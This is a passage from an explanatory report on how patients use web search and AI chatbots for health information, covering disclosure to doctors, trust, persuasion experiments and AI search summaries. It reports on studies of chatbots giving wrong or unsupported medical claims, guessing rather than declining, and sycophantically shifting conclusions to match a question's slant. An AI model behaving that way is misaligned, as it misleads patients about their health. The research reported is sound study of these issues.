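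Patients who didn't tell their doctor about a search most often feared how the doctor would react. They thought that mentioning it might seem confrontational or insulting. Cancer patients in Taiwan, where many people treat a doctor's authority much like a father's, were especially careful not to offend.

Other patients had already brought up their reading and met resistance. Some said that doctors gave short answers to close the subject or implied that patients could not inform themselves online. Patients learned to watch the doctor first and mention their reading only if the moment seemed right.

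Embarrassment also kept people silent, especially those who doubted their ability to judge medical information. They didn't know how to explain what they had found or whether it applied to them. Others forgot, ran out of time, or didn't think it was important enough to mention. Older Canadians told the researcher Silver it was easier to speak up when a family member was in the room or the doctor asked.

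Patients who don't mention their searches to the doctor may still use what they read. Some ask questions based on it without revealing the source, or suggest a diagnosis as if it were their own idea. Others silently compare the doctor's advice with what they found. If the two disagree, the patient may trust the doctor less, and the doctor has no chance to explain why the website is wrong or doesn't apply.

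The patients who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one. In Murray's survey, people who considered themselves good at judging online information were more likely to take it to a doctor. In the national survey of 5,078 Americans, those who had trouble understanding or trusting what they found were no more likely than others to ask about it. Doctors therefore probably hear disproportionately from confident patients, which could make patients who search seem more combative than they are.

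### What happened in two emergency departments

The waiting-room trial by Martin and colleagues, which randomly assigned patients to search or not before seeing a clinician, also recorded what happened during the visit. The 31 clinicians, about half of them physician assistants, rated whether they liked patients to bring in search results, from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The median answer was 16.5, and a quarter answered 1 or lower, though about 80% of all the clinicians searched the internet for medical information themselves.

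At least 249 of the 300 patients had looked something up, since 199 searched in the waiting room as part of the trial and 50 of the others had searched before they arrived. Only 13, or about one searcher in twenty, mentioned anything they had found online.

When patients did speak up, the visits seem to have gone well. Nine of the 13 raised a diagnosis that the clinician was also considering, and the clinicians felt that the information had improved shared decision-making. This response was more positive than the clinicians' general ratings would suggest. Clinicians may dislike the idea of patients bringing search results more than they dislike the actual visits, or these 13 patients may have been unusually tactful or well informed.

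Martin and colleagues found no differences between the groups in satisfaction, communication, feeling connected or shared decision-making, whether patients or clinicians gave the ratings, so a few minutes of searching did not noticeably harm the visits. The study provides almost no evidence about the effect of discussing a search, because even a large effect on 13 people, spread over three groups, would barely change the results. The researchers had also not validated their questions about the relationship. Emergency patients have usually never met their clinician before, so there is less of a relationship to damage than with a family doctor.

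### Do people tell their doctors what a chatbot said?

Phreesia, which sells software to medical practices, reports that 48% of people who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. The company has a commercial interest in how patients and practices share information, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The table compares this figure with those for web searches.

| Study | People | Share who raised what they found |
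|---|---|---|
| AlGhamdi and Moussa | Saudi outpatients who had searched the web | 72.5% |
| Newnham and colleagues | Australian cancer patients who had searched the web | More than half |
| Phreesia | People who use AI for health | About half |
| Bianco and colleagues | Italian adults who had searched the web | 25% |
| Martin and colleagues | US emergency patients, most of whom had searched the web | 4% |

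The figures for web searches alone range from 4% to 72.5%, so the single figure for chatbots can't show whether their users are more open with clinicians. Some studies asked about one visit and others about a person's habits. Patients' conditions also matter, since someone with a sprained wrist has less to discuss than someone choosing a cancer treatment.

The reasons patients don't tell doctors about their searches suggest that chatbots could help some patients speak up and discourage others. A chatbot can help a patient who doesn't know how to explain what she read by working out which parts apply to her and wording a question for the doctor. But it can worsen another patient's fear of seeming confrontational. A web page describes lupus in general, while a chatbot may tell her that her own symptoms fit lupus, and repeating that to a doctor who thinks otherwise challenges the doctor more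 directly.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 35% of US chatbot users turn to chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. These users may be better informed as a result, but they are unlikely to tell a doctor about the conversation unless the doctor asks.

### What the public fears

More Americans expect AI to harm relationships between patients and doctors than expect it to help. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reported in October on further questions from Pew's June survey. In the report's published summary, 47% say AI will make the relationship worse and 10% say better. Newsweek's Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, wrote that nearly half thought AI would "ruin" these relationships, a much stronger word than "worse."

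These questions were about AI in healthcare generally, including software that makes diagnoses, explains lab results or decides insurance claims. A person who expects harm may therefore be imagining a doctor who stares at a screen. The result is weak evidence about what happens when patients consult chatbots on their own.

It also measures expectations, and most respondents had little experience to base them on. Only 16% knew of a clinician who had used AI in their care, while 46% weren't sure. The public had similar reasons to worry about web searches, yet only about 8% of the Australian and Italian respondents said that searching had harmed the relationship. We can't predict the effect of AI from their experience, but it is a reason not to treat the 47% as a forecast.

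### A symptom of poor access to care?

In *Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First*, a commentary published in Annals of Internal Medicine in July 2026, UCLA physician Robert Shpiner argues that chatbot use is a sign that people can't reach a doctor. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). On this view, warning patients that chatbots make mistakes is correct but won't change much, because they still have an unanswered question and the same wait for an appointment.

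Patients' own accounts fit this explanation. In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, Jennifer Tucker of Wisconsin said her doctor seems to grow restless as their 15 minutes run out, whereas she often spends hours with ChatGPT. Lance Stone, a rehabilitation doctor with kidney cancer, said he can't keep asking his oncologist to repeat his good prognosis, but AI will listen "100 times a day." Such unlimited access may not benefit people who keep seeking reassurance.

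Polling supports Shpiner only in part. In KFF's March 2026 poll, about one in five people who used AI for health said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, and a similar share had trouble affording care. Larger shares wanted a quick answer, information before a visit, or privacy. However, these reasons overlap. Someone who wants an answer tonight may ask a chatbot because her doctor has no opening for three weeks, and she could truthfully choose "quick answers" in the poll.

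Shpiner also argues that rising chatbot use and falling trust in doctors are not simply cause and effect, according to Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*. The share of US adults who said they trusted doctors and hospitals a lot fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. ChatGPT did not exist for the first two and a half years of that period, so something else must have started the decline. Distrust may lead people to chatbots, and chatbots may then deepen it, but these figures can't show either.

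### Chatbots in place of a visit

One in seven people who used AI for health then avoided a visit to a clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' (2026) account of Gallup's late-2025 survey. About a quarter of adults in that survey had used AI for health in the previous month, so that is roughly one adult in 28. The figure relies on people's judgment of what they would have done without the chatbot.

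It also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. In Levine and Mehrotra's study of written cases, nearly a third of people wanted prompt care for problems that would have gone away on their own. A chatbot that persuades such a person to stay home saves her time and money, but the same advice could kill someone with a blood clot in the lungs. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers would have to track what happened to the people who stayed home. They would also need to count the people a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

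For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that chatbots are "better than nothing" for these patients. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise guess. But in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots were worse at naming the illness than people who relied on their usual sources, which are also free.

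### Rehearsing the visit

A chatbot can also prepare patients for a doctor's appointment by asking when their symptoms began, organizing their answers and suggesting questions to ask. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google and a Boston hospital, tested this with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic.

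Between April and November 2025, 100 patients had a text conversation with Google's research chatbot AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarized what it had understood and let them correct the summary. It then presented possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation over a video call and could correct mistakes afterwards. Clinic staff sent the clinicians a transcript and a summary.

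Clinicians returned surveys on 60 of the visits, but for 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the material. For 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing, and for one they rated it somewhat harmful. The ten clinicians who saw the most participants also gave interviews. They said patients arrived with organized accounts and clear questions, so the clinicians could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more discussing what to do. By contrast, they said, patients who had searched the web brought in conflicting information that did not fit their case.

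This is the closest the chatbot evidence comes to the old hope of shared decisions, but the study had no comparison group. Patients who agree to a long conversation about their symptoms may already be well organized, and the clinicians knew who had used AMIE. The patients' survey after the visit covered efficiency and attitudes to AI, so the evidence about the patient-clinician relationship comes from interviews. Brodeur and colleagues interviewed 20 patients, some right after the chat, before they had seen the clinician. The clinicians also said patients were less anxious, but the study did not measure anxiety.

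The study also removed the main obstacle that Tan and Goonawardene had identified, because the clinician already had the transcript and patients did not have to decide whether to mention the chatbot. Shpiner has suggested that ordinary clinics could do something similar by offering their own chatbot and having staff review the conversations the next day. A patient who consults ChatGPT at home still has to bring it up.

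Of the 100 patients who talked to AMIE, 98 kept their appointment with a clinician. One of the others had recovered, and the clinic had to cancel the other's video visit because she was outside Massachusetts. But all of them had booked before they talked to AMIE and were advised during the chat to discuss its suggestions with a clinician, so their behavior is a poor guide to what people do when they ask a chatbot whether to book at all.

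The conversations may have influenced the clinicians as well. In 25 of the 44 surveys, they said the AMIE chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. This is an improvement if the chatbot has collected better facts. But some supervising physicians worried that clinicians could anchor on the chatbot's list. Clinicians could then repeat errors they were supposed to catch.

### A second opinion that answers back

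After an appointment, a patient can tell a chatbot what her doctor said and ask whether it is right. Unlike a web page, the chatbot can respond to that specific advice, and may explain it, defend it or object to it. In Pew's June survey, 42% of chatbot users had used one to learn more about a clinician's diagnosis, compared with 29% who had used one to help decide whether to see a clinician. Many of the 42% probably just wanted an explanation, but Pew did not ask how often the chatbot disagreed with the clinician.

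Doctors describe cases in which chatbots became a competing source of advice. Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, said patients had used conversations with chatbots to justify stopping cholesterol medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. Some patients respond to his recommendations by saying they will ask AI, and he wonders why they came. Another physician told Scientific American that he might spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice. A dentist told Tanatarova about patients who arrive expecting expensive work because a chatbot had examined a photo of their teeth.

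These accounts show that such conflicts occur, but not how often. Doctors notice when a patient quotes a chatbot to dispute their advice, but if a chatbot persuades a hesitant patient to keep taking her medication, she renews the prescription and the doctor never learns why.

A patient who trusts a chatbot over her doctor isn't necessarily making a mistake. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' and found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans. They considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Most of the clinicians could read AMIE's conversation first, so their opinions were not independent of it.

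To measure the effect on patients, researchers could randomly assign people leaving an appointment to discuss the doctor's advice with a chatbot, search the web for it, or do neither. They would then record whether the patients understood the advice, still trusted the doctor and followed the treatment. Independent experts would also need to judge the advice, because following bad advice should not count as a good outcome.

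A chatbot that disagrees with a doctor has not examined the patient and usually has only her account of the visit. She may have left out the detail that explains the doctor's decision, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out symptoms. Jordan Dale, a physician at Houston Methodist Hospital, says missing context is one reason chatbot answers go wrong. He wants patients to use ChatGPT Health but to show him the conversation (Benton 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). The doctor can then see what the chatbot advised and what the patient forgot to tell it.

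## Does one confident answer persuade more than a page of links?

When a doctor and a chatbot disagree, the patient has to decide which to believe, and she usually can't check the medical claims herself. She may judge each answer by how well it reads and where it came from. Apparent authority is the credibility an answer gains this way, whether or not it is correct. Chatbot answers should have a lot of it because they are clear, complete and addressed to the person who asked.

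Experiments have not found that people who research a topic with a chatbot change their beliefs more than people who search the web. Chatbots can change opinions a great deal when researchers instruct them to persuade, but the effect seems to depend more on how many claims they make than on how confident they sound.

### How searchers decided what to trust

People who searched the web seldom examined the results closely, and *Credibility in Web Search Engines* (2012) links this to their great trust in search engines. *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017) cites a 2012 survey in which 73% of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. It also describes research in which people often saw Google as the source of the information rather than a go-between, so people were already trusting Google as a source long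 before it wrote its own answers.

Wardle, Urbani and Wang's *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes a related problem called source blindness, in which people fail to notice where each piece of content comes from when different kinds appear in the same format and place. A results page has this problem, but it at least names the website next to each link. A chatbot can present a hospital's advice and a supplement seller's claim in the same voice and paragraph.

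A single answer can also hide disagreement. Someone who searches for St. John's wort, a herb people take for depression, may see one page that recommends it and another that warns against combining it with other drugs. The contradiction gives her a reason to keep reading. A chatbot might explain both points, but if it mentions only one, nothing in the answer prompts her to check the other. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) observe that a conversation spares people the work of choosing between sources but leaves them to judge the answer alone.

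The more people used the disagreement between search results, the more they lose when a single answer replaces those results. Few students in Pogacar's experiment benefited from the correct results on misleading pages, so readers like them would lose little protection.

### Single answers on the results page

Before Google used language models to write answers, it showed featured snippets, which are single answers copied from one web page. Research reviewed by Hu and colleagues found that snippets attract attention and keep people on the results page longer. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), a study of how people check news stories, cites evidence that inaccurate snippets significantly affect judgments of credibility. But a snippet comes from a single site that the reader can identify, and for health questions it was usually a reliable one, such as the Mayo Clinic's.

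AI summaries combine several pages and are common for health questions. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in seven countries and got an AI-written result for 51% of those about health. Across all topics, Google returned one for 49% of queries worded as questions but only 16% of those worded as statements, so someone who types a full question is more likely to see a single answer than someone who types a few keywords.

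The best evidence that these summaries influence people comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary emphasizing benefits, some had one emphasizing harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of the usual spread between people. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group past about a tenth of the others.

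Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than summaries in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. Those summaries were also the only ones that clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Participants who saw no summary also had one less thing to read. The experiment therefore can't show whether people trusted the summary more because it came from an AI or would have responded the same way to any one-sided paragraph in that position. To find out, researchers would need to keep the text in the box but attribute it to a different source, or move it into one of the ordinary results.

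### When the summary is wrong

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found errors in Google's AI Overviews about health. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. One summary listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity called "completely wrong information," according to Search Engine Journal. Pap tests screen for cervical cancer, so a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer who reads this might decide not to see a doctor because her last result was normal.

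Journalists who look for errors will find some, so these cases don't show how common errors are. A later analysis, reported in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews had no support in the sources the summary cited. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the link to check it won't find support for it there.

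Few readers may open the links, because a link can reassure people even if they don't click on it. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral found that people trusted AI-written answers more when references were added. Invalid or invented references increased trust as much as genuine ones.

Google says its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the Guardian found no such warning when people were first shown medical advice. The warnings were below the summary, in smaller and lighter type, which Google did not deny.

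### Can people tell a good medical answer from a bad one?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people notice when an AI's medical answer is poor. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who or what had written the answers.

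| Average rating | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the public trusts AI too much. In a separate experiment, participants couldn't tell which answers came from doctors and were right about half the time.

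The ratings fit the idea of apparent authority, since people found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', regardless of accuracy. The doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, some with typing errors. But the answers also differed in content, so the experiment can't show that clear writing caused the higher ratings.

"Less accurate" also covers more than dangerous advice, since an answer fell into that group if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate. When other physicians rated all the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. Members of the public who rated the two about equally were therefore close to expert opinion.

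People rated the AI's more accurate answers slightly higher than its less accurate ones on every measure in the table, so they may have noticed some difference. But they still judged 87% of the less accurate answers to be valid, and readers that lenient would accept most bad advice.

Current models write far better answers than GPT-3, so people should now see fewer poor ones. People's ability to spot the remaining poor answers has probably not improved as much, and may have got worse if the errors are harder to notice. The participants also had no illness of their own and read only one short answer to each question. A real patient might know that an answer did not fit her symptoms.

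### What people say about trusting chatbots

When asked directly, most people express doubts about chatbots. In a Pew survey from the fall of 2025, only 18% of those who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. The figure was 65% for information from doctors and other providers and nearly half for major health websites. Pew asked only people who used chatbots for health to rate them, though some coverage could give the impression that 18% of all Americans trust chatbots.

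Only about 23% of users said the information was not too accurate or not at all accurate, which leaves nearly 60% somewhere between that and highly accurate. Among people who used chatbots often, 45% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users. Good experiences may have built frequent users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more.

People who ask health questions of both chatbots and search engines seem to trust them about equally. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who had used both this way. Respondents found chatbots less useful than search engines but also less biased, more human and less likely to cause negative feelings such as distress. Their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the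 two. Mendel suggests that people see search engines as more competent but suspect them of serving advertisers, and that these effects on trust offset each other.

Li and Aral showed people the same text from AI Overviews, presented either as an AI's answer or as an ordinary search result. People trusted the text less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought AI had written it. Reis and colleagues (2024) also found that labeling medical advice as AI-made lowered trust in it. In Shekar's study, labels made little difference overall, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor as the author.

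These label experiments keep the text the same, so they measure only the effect of the source's name. In everyday use, the name and the writing both affect trust. A chatbot label may lower trust in an answer while the answer's clarity raises it, so readers could still trust the answer more than a badly written web page.

### Doubting chatbots and following their advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people what they did with the health information they found online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 48.4% had followed the advice and 19.4% had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

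Yun and Bickmore see the lower rate of following advice as a sign of caution. The lower rate of checking suggests the opposite, unless people didn't check answers they were going to ignore. People may also have asked chatbots about less serious matters, or used them after reading about the topic elsewhere. The 19.4% represents just 12 people, so the true rate among such users could plausibly be from about 11% to 31%.

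Wardle and colleagues describe a survey of 2,406 Americans in which about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information. Of those users, 31% said they had changed medications because of what they learned, and 36% had asked for a referral. The survey did not establish whether the medication changes were wise or whether a doctor had approved them.

People can rely heavily on a chatbot they distrust, because reliance also depends on how good their alternatives are. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right about her rash. She would not call it very accurate in a survey. But if her own guess has only a 40% chance of being right and the next appointment is in three weeks, following the chatbot is sensible.

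Wardle and colleagues saw similar trade-offs when they observed 27 people looking up health questions in the summer and fall of 2024. The participants used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa while explaining their thinking aloud. Some used ChatGPT even though they doubted its accuracy, because it was quick and clear or gave them better search terms. Participants often skipped Google's AI Overviews and went to the ordinary results. But a researcher sat with them and asked whether they trusted each answer, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone.

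People may also trust a particular answer more than they trust chatbots in general. A user can believe that chatbots often make things up and still find an answer about her rash convincing because it mentions her new detergent and contains no obvious mistake. A survey about chatbots measures her general opinion, but her decision depends on whether she believes that answer.

Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. Labeling messages as AI-generated lowers trust, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the labels did not make messages less persuasive. Similarly, in Allam's vaccination experiment, people's ratings of the quality of web pages had almost no relationship to their attitudes afterwards.

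### Chatbots and search compared directly

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to compare how chatbots and web search change beliefs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of them and, before and after, rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four on a seven-point scale.

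| Change in agreement on researched topics | Chatbot | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Average time spent on the research | 17.9 minutes | 19.8 minutes |

Both tools made people slightly better informed. The chatbot group's changes look larger, but people's answers also shifted on topics they had not researched. After accounting for those shifts, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 points with search and by 0.02 points more with a chatbot.

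The researchers conclude that the two tools are equally effective, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Before the experiment, they decided to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. The plausible range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, but the whole range would have to fall within 0.05 of zero to show that the tools were equivalent. The chatbot's effect could be anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times that of search.

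Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two nationally representative experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People used ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. The ChatGPT users learned more than those without help, but their learning and confidence did not differ substantially from those of the Google users. If a single fluent answer made people unusually sure of themselves, the ChatGPT users should have been more confident than the Google users.

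In a third experiment, reported in *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a digital guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and overestimated their own knowledge less. Apparent authority is dangerous when the claims are wrong, but this chatbot's users were less likely to see wrong claims because it used official material.

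In all three experiments, people could get mostly accurate information with either tool. The results are therefore good evidence that chatbots can inform people as well as search does on such topics, but weak evidence about the effect of apparent authority, which matters most when the answer is wrong. Bean and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that effect, because the chatbots' suggestions were often wrong and users did worse than people who relied on their usual sources. However, it measured users' conclusions, not how much a chatbot had changed their beliefs.

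A better test would show everyone the same wrong claim about a treatment, but some people would see it in a chatbot's reply, some in an AI summary above ordinary links, and some on one page among ten results. Researchers would record what people believed before and after, and whether they looked for a second source. If apparent authority makes a claim more persuasive, more people should accept the claim from the chatbot, and fewer should check it.

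### When the model's job is to persuade

A source informs people if it brings their beliefs closer to the evidence, and it persuades them if it brings their beliefs closer to a position it argues for. A leaflet that uses accurate facts to get people vaccinated does both, but an effective advertisement for a useless supplement only persuades. The experiments in which people did research with chatbots mostly measured whether they became better informed, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion.

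Researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people in the UK. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who were paid to prepare and could win bonuses.

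| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | – |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | – |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 54 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 9.7 | 55 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 | 294 |

AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But the limits also changed length and speed, so the experiment doesn't prove that having fewer claims made the difference.

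Confident wording, by contrast, does not explain the result. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. This suggests that, for a health question, a long answer full of specific facts may persuade people more than a short one that sounds certain.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Shekar similarly found, with much older models, that poor medical answers seemed nearly as valid as good ones.

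Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but someone could decide to stop a drug or skip a scan within a day, before the effect fades.

None of these experiments included a page of links, so they can't show that AI persuades better than search. The researchers also told the chatbot which side to take, which no one does in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to persuade people and found no effect on their knowledge. But they had it argue for a randomly chosen side, so it would have pushed some people toward false statements and others away from them, and these changes could have cancelled out in the average.

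### An experiment on cancer screening

In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Participants either read an unrelated story, a patient summary written by experts or a single message from GPT-4.1, or talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year.

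Compared with the unrelated story, the chatbot raised the intention to have a stool test by 13.8 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the expert text by 7.5. For colonoscopy, which is more unpleasant, the AI did no better than the expert text. Two clinicians checked 100 of the AI's messages and found them all accurate.

The experts' summary explained the screening recommendations, while the AI messages were written to motivate people, with appeals to family responsibility and details matched to the reader's age and gender, so an expert who was trying to persuade might have done just as well. The study also measured intentions to get screened, which people often don't follow through on.

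The trial is more useful on whether conversation adds anything to a single answer. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message, but Sehgal and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did find a significant difference for political opinions, where a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

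The two findings may not conflict. Those percentages amount to about three or four points on a 100-point scale. In the screening trial, the results for the stool test were compatible with anything from a 4.8-point advantage for the chatbot to a 3-point advantage for the message. That range includes a benefit of the size found for politics.

The participants who talked to the chatbot knew it was an AI, while those who read the single message were not told who wrote it. The two groups' intentions rose by similar amounts, so knowing they were talking to an AI did not visibly protect people from its influence. A warning about the AI's purpose may work better than a label identifying it as AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a warning before a model tried to change their minds, and in one experiment some also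 learned what the model had been told to achieve. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't expect it to argue for anything, so a similar warning might mean less to them.

### Has the chatbot earned its confident tone?

If readers can't reliably spot a chatbot's false claims, their safety depends on how often it makes them. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, June 2026) reported a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic." This average can hide large differences between the models.

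Models differ especially in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. By this measure, some models guess far more often than others.

A model that guesses often doesn't necessarily make more errors overall. One that can correctly answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on 60% of the rest makes six errors, as does one that can answer only 40 and guesses on 10% of the rest. But guessing matters to someone with a rare disease or an unusual combination of drugs, because a model is more likely to lack the answer. She would probably learn this from a model that rarely guesses, but one that guesses often could easily give her a guess written as fluently as everything else.

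Li and Aral's results suggest that showing readers how certain the model is may not solve this problem. When they highlighted parts of AI answers in color to mark high or low confidence, people trusted the answers less, even when the highlighting marked high confidence. Readers seem to have taken any mention of uncertainty as a reason to doubt the whole answer. A company that adds such markings could therefore make an accurate product look worse than a competitor's product that presents guesses without marking them as uncertain.

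## Does a chatbot that adapts to its user strengthen what the user already believes?

Two people can ask a chatbot about the same symptom and get different answers. The difference is useful if it reflects their age, medicines or other symptoms, but harmful if the chatbot changes its medical assessment to match what they hope or fear, which is a form of sycophancy. All nine models in a large 2026 test did this at least some of the time, although the ones patients are most likely to use did it less than average. Most such tests examine what chatbots write, and few measure how it affects readers' beliefs.

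A chatbot's answer can depend on how the user words the question, any beliefs they state, earlier messages in the conversation, and stored information such as memories of past chats or medical records. Search engines also used some of these, but much less.

| What the answer depends on | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Strongly | Yes |
| A belief the user states | Only as more words to match | Yes; the model can agree or disagree |
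| Earlier messages | For about ten minutes on Google in 2012 | The whole conversation |
| Stored information | Mainly location and being logged in | In some products, past chats and medical records |

### Search results barely depended on the searcher

In the early 2010s, many people worried that search engines trapped users in a "filter bubble" by showing them only what they already liked. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) measured how much results varied between users. In 2012 and 2013, 200 people with Google accounts ran the same 80 searches, while new accounts with almost no history ran each search at the same moment. Even two new accounts sometimes got different results, so the researchers subtracted that random variation. On average, 11.7% of Google's results differed because of personalization, as did 15.8% of Bing's in a similar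 test with 100 people. Health questions such as "what is gout" were among the least personalized on Google.

The researchers then created accounts that differed in only one respect. Location and being logged in affected the results, but the user's age, gender and search history did not. The researchers used some accounts for a month to search and click like members of a particular age or income group, and the results still matched those of accounts with no history. Google did adjust results based on the previous search for about ten minutes afterward. Someone who looked up "hawaii" and then the clothing chain Urban Outfitters saw the chain's stores in Hawaii.

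These measurements come from the same period as many of the studies of health searching, though search engines have changed since then. Two people who typed the same words saw nearly the same page, so if the page favored what a searcher already suspected, the main reason was probably the words she typed.

### Leading questions

People ask chatbots leading questions, as they did with search engines. *"What's Up, Doc?"* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from real health conversations. A chatbot could in principle ignore the slant of a question.

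In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used 6,614 pairs of questions to test whether models do this. One question in a pair might ask how effective a treatment is, and the other how ineffective it is. Both came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so they differed only in wording. Another model judged what each answer concluded about the treatment. Across eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

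The slant of the question therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that occurred by chance. Some of these disagreements were probably minor, since the judge treated "no difference" and "uncertain" as separate conclusions. But wording may matter more in everyday use than in this test, because a chatbot that searches the web before answering could find different pages for "garlic cures colds" and "garlic is useless for colds," just as a search engine would.

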